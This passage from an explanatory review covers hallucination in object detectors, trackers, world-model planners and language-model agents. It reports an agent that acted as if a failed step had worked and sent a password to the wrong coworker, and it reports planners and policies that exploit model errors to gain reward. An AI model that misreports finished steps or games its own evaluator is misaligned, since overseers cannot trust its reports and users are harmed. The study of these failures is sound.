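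To reduce these false detections, the researchers continued training the detector on its original data plus about 2,000 pictures of lookalikes labelled as background. They also tried a filter that rejects a detection if its internal features are too far from those of familiar objects. The table gives the number of false detections for detectors trained on the driving dataset.

| Detector and test set | Original | Filter only | Retrained | Retrained with filter |
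|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLOv10, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN, near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN, far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
| RT-DETR, near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR, far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |

For YOLOv10 on the near set, retraining reduced false detections from 0.70 per image to 0.13, and the filter brought them down to 0.08. Retraining also lowered mean average precision, a standard summary of detection accuracy, by about one percentage point from a starting value of about 26. The filter's threshold also rejects roughly one in 20 detections on familiar images. Retraining did not noticeably worsen detection of small and heavily hidden objects, though Wu and colleagues think this is probably because the detector was already poor at finding them.

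None of these figures is a rate per hour of driving. The test sets contain only scenes with no vehicles, people or traffic signs, and a car's camera rarely records such scenes.

Test labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues examined an older test set that researchers had used for the same purpose and found that about 13 per cent of the detected objects belonged to known classes. If a detector correctly found a car in one of those pictures, the test counted it as a hallucination. These labelling mistakes raised the measured false-positive rate by about 10 percentage points for everyday photographs and 6 for driving scenes. Lee and colleagues follow the same standard benchmark, so some of PLUM's apparent errors may also be correct detections.

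The remedy has a more serious drawback on the road. Detectors trained on driving data often reported horses as pedestrians, with more than 1,000 such errors on a set of horse photographs. After Wu and colleagues retrained one on 100 horse pictures labelled as background, about 300 errors remained. But a car will at least brake if its detector reports a horse as a pedestrian, whereas if the detector learns to treat the horse as background, the planner may receive no report of an object there. The usual scoring would not count this as a missed detection, because "horse" is not one of the detector's classes. Flagging the box as unknown, as PLUM does, seems safer, since the planner can still avoid the object.

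### Objects inferred from their surroundings

Detectors sometimes report an object where there is only background. Wu and colleagues found that a detector often reported birds in pictures of green, leafy backgrounds. Maps of the image areas that contributed most to these detections highlighted the vegetation. Most birds in the training photographs were presumably near plants, so the network could learn to report a bird from either the bird's own features or the leaves, and ordinary training does little to separate the two. A detector reported an offshore drilling platform as a boat, possibly for the same reason.

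A cleaner test removes an object from its usual place. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles and marked where each of 22 parts was or should have been. They trained three detectors on the visible parts and counted how many missing parts the detectors reported in roughly the right place. RetinaNet reported 62 per cent of these and YOLOv3 64 per cent, against 28 per cent for Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN differed this much even though they had scored about the same on ordinary detection accuracy.

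The bicycles all stood in similar poses, which made it easy to learn where a saddle belongs. The "missing" category also included hidden parts, such as a saddle under a plastic bag. A detector that reports the covered saddle is correct about the bicycle, even though the saddle is not visible in the image.

### What a higher threshold loses

A confidence threshold cannot always separate phantoms from real objects, because a phantom may score higher than a real object. If a shadow scores 0.40 and a pedestrian at dusk scores 0.35, any threshold that removes the shadow also removes the pedestrian.

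*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested two detectors that search for whatever the user names. It ran them at their default thresholds and at lower ones, on a small set of images in which an editor had removed an essential part of an object.

| Detector and threshold | Found the part in the original | Correctly found nothing in the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, default | 47% | 84% |
| OWLv2, lower | 81% | 42% |
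| YOLOE, default | 8% | 97% |
| YOLOE, lower | 70% | 54% |

Raising OWLv2's threshold from the lower value to the default cuts false reports on edited images from 58 per cent to 16 per cent, but increases the share of real parts it misses from 19 per cent to 53 per cent. YOLOE's default setting is plainly unsuitable here because it detects almost no parts at all, which is also why it almost never reports one that isn't there.

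Wu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on driving images when they changed Faster R-CNN, which normally ignores background scores, to discard any region whose most probable class was background. Precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, rose from 61 to 76 per cent. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, fell from 72 to 64 per cent. For every 1,000 real objects, that is about 250 fewer false detections and 77 more missed objects. Many of the discarded detections involved small or partly hidden objects or poorly lit scenes, and pedestrians are also hard to see in these conditions.

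Whether avoiding 250 phantoms is worth 77 misses depends partly on which objects the detector misses, since a parked car on the far side of the road may not matter.

### One phantom in 100,000 frames

Even a very low error rate adds up when a detector processes several images a second. Suppose a car's detector reports one phantom object per 100,000 frames. At 10 frames a second, it would report one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes.

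An engineer might require an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the planner reacts. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be (1/100,000)³, or one in 10¹⁵. The car would react to a nonexistent object about once every three million years of continuous driving. The rule would delay the response to a real pedestrian by two frames, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels less than three metres.

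The detector's errors are correlated across consecutive frames because the frames look alike. The car moves only 1.4 metres between them, so a shadow 30 metres ahead has almost the same shape and background in each. A network that mistakes the shadow for a pedestrian in one frame will probably do so again in the next. Random sensor noise, by contrast, changes from frame to frame, so averaging can reduce it.

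Suppose a phantom in one frame has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the next, and one frame in 100,000 still contains a phantom. Phantoms then last 10 frames on average, so the car meets 0.036 separate phantoms an hour. The chance that a phantom lasts at least three frames is 0.9², or 81 per cent, so the three-frame rule removes only about a fifth of them, and one passes roughly every 34 hours. The 90 per cent is an assumption, but even at 50 per cent a quarter of the phantoms would pass.

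Motro and Ghosh show how the independence assumption can make a tracker far too confident. In a recorded street scene, their detector repeatedly reported a vehicle beside the road, apparently because of a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. Each detection had a confidence of only about 0.15. With four such detections and some simplified assumptions about how often false ones occur, a tracker that treats them as independent calculates the probability of a real vehicle as

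0.15⁴ / (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) = 0.998.

The later detections should have added very little, because all four had the same cause.

### How tracking keeps a phantom alive

A tracker links detections across frames and estimates how each object is moving. It has to tolerate gaps, since detectors often lose a real object for a moment. In another example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker is 99.9 per cent sure of a car ahead when the detector misses it three times running. If the tracker treats the misses as independent, with a 5 per cent chance of each, its estimate that the car exists drops to 11 per cent. If it allows for misses also coming in runs, the estimate falls only to 87.5 per cent.

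The same tolerance for missed detections also keeps phantom objects in the tracker. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object only after nine consecutive missed detections. At 10 frames a second, such a tracker could keep a phantom for most of a second after the detector stopped reporting it. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 12 metres in that time.

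A phantom can last much longer if the detector keeps reporting it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one in recorded driving data that persisted for 19 seconds (39 frames), about 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car. It would have passed the three-frame rule after about a second. The braking needed in any one frame was moderate, but Kaul and colleagues estimated the total unnecessary loss of speed at 26 kilometres an hour.

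Motro and Ghosh track false objects as well as real ones. Their tracker estimates whether each object is genuine, assuming that a false vehicle is unlikely to move and tends to disappear as the viewing angle changes. This raised a standard score, which combines false reports, misses and confused identities, from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with their simple one. The tests covered only vehicles. The assumption about movement would be riskier for pedestrians, who may be standing still as they wait at the kerb.

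### Is "hallucination" a new name for a false positive?

Engineers already had a term, "false positive", for an object that a detector reports but that isn't there. If "hallucination" means the same thing, it adds only the suggestion that the detector has a mind.

But "false positive" covers many errors that nobody would call invention. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites a rule that accepts a detected car only if the overlap between its box and the true one is at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes cover together. A box of the right size that is a fifth of a car's length too far forward reaches only 67 per cent, so it counts as a false positive even though the car is there. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) describes a scoring method that also counts the extra time as a false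 positive when a track outlasts a real object. A radar ghost is a false positive too, but its cause is in the sensor record.

To call a false positive a "hallucination" in the narrow sense is to claim that the learned model supplied content that the sensor data do not support. That claim can be wrong even when the false positive is certain, so the two terms are not synonyms. The cause also affects the repair, because retraining a network won't fix a misaligned lidar.

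Sources differ on whether a real object given the wrong name counts as a hallucination. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) includes such errors, using "object hallucination" for the prediction of "non-existent or incorrect objects". Ultralytics, a company that develops YOLO software, says in its glossary entry *Hallucination in LLMs* that labelling a car as a truck is a classification error, not a hallucination. By that rule, the horse reported as a pedestrian would also be a classification error, though Wu and colleagues call it a hallucination. It is closer to what a clinician would call an illusion. A bird reported among leaves, with no animal in the picture, better fits the narrow sense of hallucination.

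Justifying the narrow claim requires showing that the sensor record was sound and contained no adequate evidence of a pedestrian. A "no pedestrian here" label is not enough to show this. For example, the labels in Kaul and colleagues' data mark the 19-second phantom as false, but they do not by themselves rule out a lidar reflection.

When Wu and colleagues ran the same images through a retrained detector, most of the false detections disappeared, so those detections must have depended on what the first network had learned. This doesn't prove that the images lacked support for them, because retraining might also teach a detector to ignore projected figures, even though the camera records them.

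It is difficult to decide what counts as support for a detection. A detector calculates every result from its input, so some pixels always contribute, even if they show only leaves. Calling a detection unsupported therefore has to mean that a competent judge, such as a person looking at the same image, would not think those pixels justify it. People will agree more readily about an empty patch of road than about a dark shape at dusk, and human judgement of sparse lidar points may not be reliable enough to use.

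## What is a hallucination in a system that plans with imagined futures?

Some robots and self-driving cars choose their actions with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the system will observe next if it takes a given action. A false prediction can lead such a system to choose a bad action even when it perceives the present correctly. A person who doubts a detector's report can check the image it came from, but there is no such image for a prediction about the next two seconds.

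### How a world model imagines a future

A typical world model has three parts. An encoder compresses the camera image *o* into a list of numbers, the latent code *z*. A dynamics model combines this code with a proposed action *a* to predict the next code, and a decoder turns the prediction back into an image:

*z*ₜ = Encode(*o*ₜ), *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = Predict(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ), *ô*ₜ₊₁ = Decode(*ẑ*ₜ₊₁).

The hats mark predicted values. To look further ahead, the software feeds the predicted code back into the dynamics model with the next action, and repeats this as many times as needed. The result is a *rollout*, an imagined future for one sequence of actions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that researchers also use "world model" for other kinds of predictor. It adds that a realistic predicted future is of little use for control if it does not follow from the action.

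Suppose the car 30 metres from the crossing compares braking with driving on. It produces a rollout for each action, a scoring function rates the rollouts, and the planner chooses the action with the better score. If the rollout for driving on leaves out the pedestrian, driving on looks safe.

When the planner chooses an action, the car cannot check the rollout against sensor data, because the sensors have not yet recorded the future it predicts. After acting, the car can compare its prediction with the next real image and plan again, but it can check only the prediction for the action it took. If the model wrongly predicts that braking will cause a skid, and the planner therefore never brakes, the sensors will never record evidence that braking was safe.

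Errors can also grow from step to step, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step enlarges an existing error by 10 per cent, the error will be 21 times as large after 32 steps.

### Earlier uses in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, were calling such predictions "hallucinated" years before world models produced realistic video. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) proposed "hallucinated replay" as a remedy for compounding errors. Ordinary training uses only real states, so a model never learns what to do with its own flawed output. Talvitie added the model's own samples to the training data and trained it to predict the correct next state from them. In several of the paper's examples, this allowed effective planning, while models trained only on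 real experience failed badly. Talvitie included these false states deliberately, as Xiao and colleagues did with imaginary walls in their robot training.

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, used the word for a defect. They studied Dyna, a method in which an agent learns from simulated experience as well as real experience. The agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each real or simulated step to a new state *s*′ with reward *r*, it moves that estimate towards

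*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a robot can step into a wall. The robot can never be inside the wall, so it never corrects its initial value for that state. If that value is 10, the reward is 0 and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, each simulated step moves the value of walking into the wall towards 9. Bumping into the real wall lowers this estimate, but further simulated steps can raise it again.

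Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated. Their remedy runs the model backwards from states the agent has visited and updates the values of imagined states towards those of real ones. The false values then mostly affect states the agent will never reach. This version worked better with an imperfect model, both in an environment they designed to expose the problem and in three standard ones.

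### Three places where a rollout goes wrong

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies modern world models that generate images. It defines a hallucination as an output that is fluent and visually plausible, "yet decoupled from reality". Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking machines and arcade games, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks. Because they had the simulators, they could check what a sequence of actions would really have led to.

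The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure. *Perceptual* hallucination happens in the encoder and decoder, which the paper calls the tokenizer. Given a maze it has never seen, the tokenizer may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. This error occurs before the model has predicted anything, and it resembles the error of the detector that reported a giraffe as a horse.

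In *action-marginalized* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. A planner that compares braking with continuing to drive would then get nearly the same future for both. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between examples and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10 per cent, they count the actions as ignored.

In *scene-diverging* hallucination, physically implausible things happen as the rollout proceeds, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it matches the real future no better than repeating the last real image would.

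### Signals that need no correct answer

A robot cannot measure these failures while it plans, because it does not yet know the real future. Hansen and Wang therefore looked for warning signs in the model's own calculations. The first is the round-trip residual,

*u*ᵣ = ‖*ẑ* − Encode(Decode(*ẑ*))‖.

The software decodes the predicted code into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the new code is from the original, a distance called the residual. A code for a familiar kind of scene should come back almost unchanged, while a corrupted one should not. The residual averaged about 3.8 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 1.1 on a set of familiar ones. In principle, a false but familiar scene, such as a maze with the wrong walls, could still pass this check.

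The other two signals depend on how the dynamics model generates a prediction by removing random noise in several steps. *Flow instability* measures how much the estimate is still changing in the later steps. *Inter-seed variance* measures how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different noise. Hansen and Wang divide all three signals by the amount of motion in the scene, since more motion would otherwise raise them even when the model predicts well.

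On about 9,000 held-out sequences, higher values of each signal were strongly associated with worse rollouts (the rank correlation was about 0.80 in magnitude). But motion alone was almost as informative for one kind of failure. In the table below, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Detecting ignored actions | Detecting divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
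| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |

One possible reason is how Hansen and Wang define divergence. Repeating the last image is almost unbeatable in a scene that hardly moves, so still scenes easily count as divergent. Dividing by a small amount of motion also raises the three signals. The result for ignored actions is better evidence that the signals detect something beyond motion.

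### Retraining the right part

Hansen and Wang then adapted the model to ten unseen tasks, using 50 new recordings per task. They varied who or what chose the actions in those recordings and which parts of the model they retrained. To collect the targeted data, a planner searched for action sequences with a high predicted residual and ran them in the simulator, so the new recordings would cover what the model predicted badly.

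| New data | Parts retrained | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout compared with repeating the last image (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No movement | Dynamics | 17.2 | −11.7 | not reported |
| No movement | Tokenizer and dynamics | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | Dynamics | 17.2 | −11.3 | not reported |
| Random actions | Tokenizer and dynamics | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
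| Targeted | Tokenizer and dynamics | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | Tokenizer and dynamics | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | Tokenizer and dynamics | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | Tokenizer and dynamics | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Each 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold change in squared error. With the random-action data, retraining the dynamics alone left the rollouts with roughly 13 times the squared error of a repeated image. Retraining the tokenizer as well reduced the error to about half that of a repeated image. The dynamics-only model had learned to respond more strongly to actions, but its representation of the scene was still wrong. An engineer who knew only that the model hallucinated might have kept retraining the dynamics without much success.

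The planning scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the system performed when it used the model to choose actions. Choosing actions at random scored 0.118. Adding targeted data raised the score from 0.276 to 0.325, about 90 per cent of the score with expert data. But the scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. On ten familiar tasks, combining all the data gave a lower score (0.308) than human play alone (0.384), which is hard to explain except as noise.

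Retraining on recordings without movement greatly improved the images in the rollouts, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.163. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions. If Hansen and Wang retrained that policy on the same recordings, it may have learned to do nothing.

### Why planners seek out errors

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result. A prediction can be good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the planner favors errors that make a plan look better than it is.

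Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0. The model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 on average, and gets 0. With 10,000 plans, the highest estimate would be nearly 3.9 on average.

If one of the 100 plans were replaced with one worth 1, such as gentle braking, and the model estimated its value exactly, the planner would almost certainly reject it, because at least one of the other 99 is nearly sure to look better. Searching still helps when the plans' true values differ, though less than it seems to. If those values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 3.5 but is really worth about 1.8. Errors on similar plans are usually correlated, which reduces the effect, because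 an error shared by every plan does not change their order.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how searching for longer affects a planner's success. Their main planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next 300 from around those. In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a goal through a door between two rooms. The planner's current plan worked in 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner had abandoned a working plan for a failing one in 52 per cent of the problems it had solved at some point.

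The effect varied across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and six lost 8 per cent or less. Hansen and Wang's planner ran only three rounds of 32 candidates, so it was less exposed to the problem.

Scores computed from the predicted future hardly distinguished failing plans from working ones. The predicted cost scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the best alternative reached 0.63. Hansen and Wang's 0.80 was measured on held-out recordings, so it may not hold for plans that a planner selected because they looked good.

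Tian and colleagues found that checking the actions worked better. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action from two successive predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions did not match. With this "round-trip check", which is different from the round-trip residual, 76 per cent of the final plans in the two-room task worked. Replanning also helped. When the agent stopped each search after ten rounds, acted, and then made a second plan from its new position, it succeeded in 88 per cent of the problems even without the check.

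Training a robot's policy inside a world model carries a similar risk, because the policy can earn reward for successes that happen only in the rollout. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses this with a separate module that estimates how reliable the generated images are and adjusts the reward accordingly.

### Is the problem a lack of data?

Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate mainly because of gaps in data coverage, failing where they have seen too few examples. Their experiments give this some support. Every training task had the same number of recordings, but the recordings varied so much in length that the 20 largest tasks made up 26 per cent of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 per cent. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally represented, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on average. On unseen tasks, tokenizers that other groups had trained on far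 larger collections reconstructed images well without retraining.

The direct measures of coverage are less convincing. A nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for divergence, where motion alone scored higher. The number of frames per task was nearly useless, at 0.60 and 0.53, but it is a crude measure because a long recording can show the same thing repeatedly.

Studies of driving models provide some of the best evidence for the claim. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers gave two existing models real dashcam footage from just before a crash. Every clip ended in a collision, but the models often generated a future without one. Human drivers and safety operators resolve most dangerous situations before they become crashes, so the training data almost always show such situations ending safely. The researchers trained a model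 on about 6,200 crash clips as well as routine driving, and they report that it predicts collisions more faithfully and rarely predicts false ones in normal traffic. Training on more uneventful driving would probably not have had this effect.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, controlled coverage directly by changing how often the training data showed actions other than a default one. They measured *regret*, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 on average for a random one. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, the model had a regret of 0.73 when only 0.5 per cent of clips showed other actions. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced it to about 0.3. Adding 300 clips where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38, no better than collecting more of the same data. Coverage mattered here,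 but the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to where coverage was missing, which is a problem for using a model's own warning signs to decide what data to collect.

Kim and colleagues also found that realistic video did not indicate a good decision. The 22 per cent of decisions with the most accurate video, by a standard measure, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

Other failures have different causes. Tian and colleagues traced the high failure rate in the two-room task to mislabelled data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, so the model underestimated the effect of the agent's actions and the planner chose movements that were too large. More recordings with the same labels would not have fixed this. After further training with corrected positions, 82 per cent of the final plans worked. The same amount of training with the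 original labels achieved 42 per cent on a smaller set of problems.

A model may also lack information about the scene in front of it. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026), rollouts started from an image that didn't show the robot's arm, and the model then generated an arm that was deformed or too thick. More footage of that robot might help the model predict the arm's shape, but showing the arm in the starting image would be a more direct remedy.

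Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their results may not hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots with sensor noise and a partial view. Kim and colleagues partly test this, and their findings also held for a pretrained video model with two billion parameters and for real footage of a robot pushing blocks. But because the footage was already recorded, they could not carry out the alternative actions and had to score them with a separate model.

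Sensor noise can also put false content into a rollout. In a simulator, the starting image is always right, so any false content must come from the world model. On a road, a reflection could make a nonexistent object appear in the starting image, and even a good world model would then include that object in its predictions.

### When a wrong prediction is a hallucination

In the narrow sense, a hallucination is false content that the model adds without support from the sensor record. The false maze walls fit this definition because the starting image shows the real walls. The definition is harder to apply to a prediction, since every prediction adds something that the sensors have not recorded.

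Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give an example in which the fault lies partly in the question. In a simulated drive, a red car came out of a side street. They asked world models what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The simulator showed that the red car would still have appeared, but the model left it out. The model had received only the images from before the red car came into view, so it had no way of knowing about it. In their notation, the model estimates

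*p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′),

the probability of a video *Y* given the earlier images *H* and the new action *a*′. The question was about

*p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*⁺),

the video that would have followed the new action, given the earlier images and also *F*⁺, the images of what really happened next. When Zhang and colleagues carried pixels from those later images over to the new viewpoint and let the unchanged model fill in the rest, they recovered much of what had been missing.

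Someone comparing the first video with the real event would call it false, but it was consistent with everything the model had been given, so it is not clearly a hallucination in the narrow sense. Whether it counts as one depends on the *reference world*, the facts used to check a system's claims, which is central to a definition by Liu and colleagues. The video is a hallucination if the reference world contains the whole drive, but not if it contains only the earlier images.

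A planner faces the same limit when a car is still hidden in a side street, but not when evidence of the car is already visible. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a failure in which a world model did not anticipate oncoming vehicles at a busy junction, and the planner wrongly turned left. To decide whether the model hallucinated an empty road, an investigator would need to know whether the model's starting images showed the vehicles or signs of them.

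Some futures are also uncertain even with a perfect view. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out or stay, and a model that generates a video of her staying has not necessarily made a mistake if she steps out. If she stays in 70 per cent of the model's rollouts, one real outcome cannot show whether that figure is right. Checking it would require counting how often people waited in many similar situations.

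## What do hallucination and confabulation mean in agents run by language models?

The systems described so far output lists of objects, estimated values or predicted images. An agent run by a language model also outputs sentences, which can be false in more ways. A household robot's text may include claims about whether a cup is on the table, whether a cupboard will open, whether the robot has finished a step or why it stopped. The last two claims are about the robot's own past, so a picture of the kitchen may not be enough to check them.

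### Where the language model fits in

A large language model generates text piece by piece, each depending on the text before it. The input, known as the context, can include an instruction, a record of earlier steps and a description of the surroundings. A vision-language model also accepts images. Both kinds of model learn from their training data which things usually go together. This helps when an instruction leaves something out, since a request to wash clothes normally implies a washing machine, but it can mislead a robot in a house without one.

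In one common design for a household robot, a perception module turns the camera image into a text list of objects. A language model uses the list and the user's instruction to write a set of goals, and conventional software works out the movements. The model never receives the image, so it depends on the list just as the planner in a car depends on the output of the car's perception system.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes two main ways of using vision-language models in cars. In one, the model makes high-level decisions and a separate driving module computes the path. In the other, the model produces the path or the control signals itself. *VLM-CASE* (2026) gives an example of each. In VLM-MPC, the model sets a desired speed and following distance, while DriveGPT4 outputs control signals and a written explanation. The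 design doesn't guarantee that this explanation describes how the model produced the control signals, though a passenger may assume it does.

A software agent works in a loop. Its context holds the task, the earlier actions and their results, and the current screen or a text description of it. The language model generates reasoning and an action, such as clicking a button. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. If the language model generates a false claim at one step, that claim can become part of the input for the next, much as errors accumulate in a world model's rollout.

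### Instructions that do not fit the room

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested what language models do when an instruction doesn't match the room. In one example, a robot is told to put knives in a dishwasher, but the kitchen doesn't have one. If the model's plan includes a dishwasher anyway, the robot might leave the knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

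Their tests used the household design described above. Each entry on the scene list gives an object, its current state and the states it could be in. The model's goals either assign a state to an object, such as "washing machine: on", or relate two objects, such as "soap inside washing machine". The researchers created 2,574 prompts by taking existing household tasks from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and making the scene and the task inconsistent with each other in four ways.

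| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Add absent objects to the instruction | A warning not to bump into the printer, in a room with no printer | Plan as before |
| Remove a necessary object from the scene list | Books must go into a carton, but the list has no books | No plan |
| Rename objects on the scene list | "Bucket" becomes "pail" | Plan as before, with the new names |
| Replace the list with an unrelated scene | A book must go on a shelf, but the list has only a scanner, a table and a floor | No plan |

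The formal test for a hallucination is

*H*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* names an object outside *O* or a state outside *S*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *x* is the model's input, *y* is its output, *O* is the set of objects in the scene and *S* is the set of permitted states. The goal that a chair be "arranged" fails because the simulator has no such state.

The test compares names, so a program can apply it without a human judge, but any mistake in the scene list can make its result wrong. If the perception module overlooked a real dishwasher, the test would count a goal that mentioned the dishwasher as a hallucination, and if the module listed a dishwasher that wasn't there, the same goal would pass. The test therefore measures agreement with the perception output, which may differ from both the sensor record and the kitchen.

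Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 models. For six of them in VirtualHome, the table shows the percentage of objects named in the goals that were not in the scene.

| Model | Original tasks | Absent objects added | Necessary object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
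| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The unrelated scene caused the most hallucinations in nearly every model. Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions state each placement, than in VirtualHome. A VirtualHome instruction may only ask the robot to write an email, so the model has to infer that it must turn on a computer.

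The failures in the table vary in seriousness. A goal of not touching an absent printer is harmless. A model that writes "bucket" where the list has "pail" has identified the right object, although software that matches names exactly will not find it. The last column is more worrying because the model planned a task that the robot could not do.

When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the soap and the washing machine from a scene, models tended to still include the machine in their goals, but not the soap. The researchers attribute this to how often certain objects occur together in the training data. Something similar may explain why the bicycle-part detectors reported saddles that weren't there.

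Models sometimes include an object even after generating reasoning that identifies it as missing. In one case, a small model's reasoning stated that the washing machine was not on the list and that this was a problem, but then included the machine because the task implied it. More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. When extended reasoning was switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination rate fell from 36.0 to 18.4 per cent in the unrelated scene but rose from 5.7 to 12.7 per cent for renamed objects.

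### Attempts to correct the plans

The researchers tried two kinds of feedback on three of the smaller models. In one, they told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to try again. In the other, they also named the absent objects. A second measure, how many of the objects known to be absent still appeared in the goals, is more informative for these tests. The figures are for the unrelated scene in VirtualHome.

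| Model | No feedback | General feedback | Absent objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen 14B | 71% | 55% | 42% |

Even after the feedback listed the absent objects, between a quarter and two-fifths of them remained. A simpler safeguard would be for ordinary software to apply the formal test and block any goal that names an absent object.

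That safeguard would not catch a plan that uses the wrong real object. When there was no washing machine to turn on, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. In another output, a model noted that there was no cat to pick up and substituted some clothes. Both goals would pass because the shower and the clothes exist. For the unrelated scene, among answers that named no absent objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned an empty plan 74 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B only 19 per cent. When just one necessary object was missing, no model in this comparison refused or returned an empty plan more than about 20 per cent of the time.

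Giving the model an image as well as the list also helped. In a small test with absent objects added to the instruction, three vision-language models included 30 to 41 per cent of those objects when given only the text list, and 24 to 36 per cent when given both. With only the image, they did slightly worse than with only the list.

No robot moved in any of these experiments, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The results on substitutions like the shower are likely to stay useful for longer, because they reveal a gap in the test.

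### Finished steps and missing buttons

For software agents, the false claim is often that an earlier action worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two coworkers about invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open Mark Johnson's conversation but failed, and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent continued as if it had switched conversations, and sent Mark's password to Mike.

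Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinated actions by whether they conflict with the task instructions, the history of earlier steps or the agent's current observation. The password message conflicts with the observation. They also separate hallucinated actions from ordinary mistakes. An agent that clicks a nonexistent button has hallucinated, while one that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software has made a mistake.

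An agent rarely takes exactly the same path twice, which makes such errors hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore saved the complete context just before a point where a hallucination was likely, then gave each model that context and asked for the next action. They used another model, o4-mini, to classify the action as faithful, hallucinated or somewhere in between.

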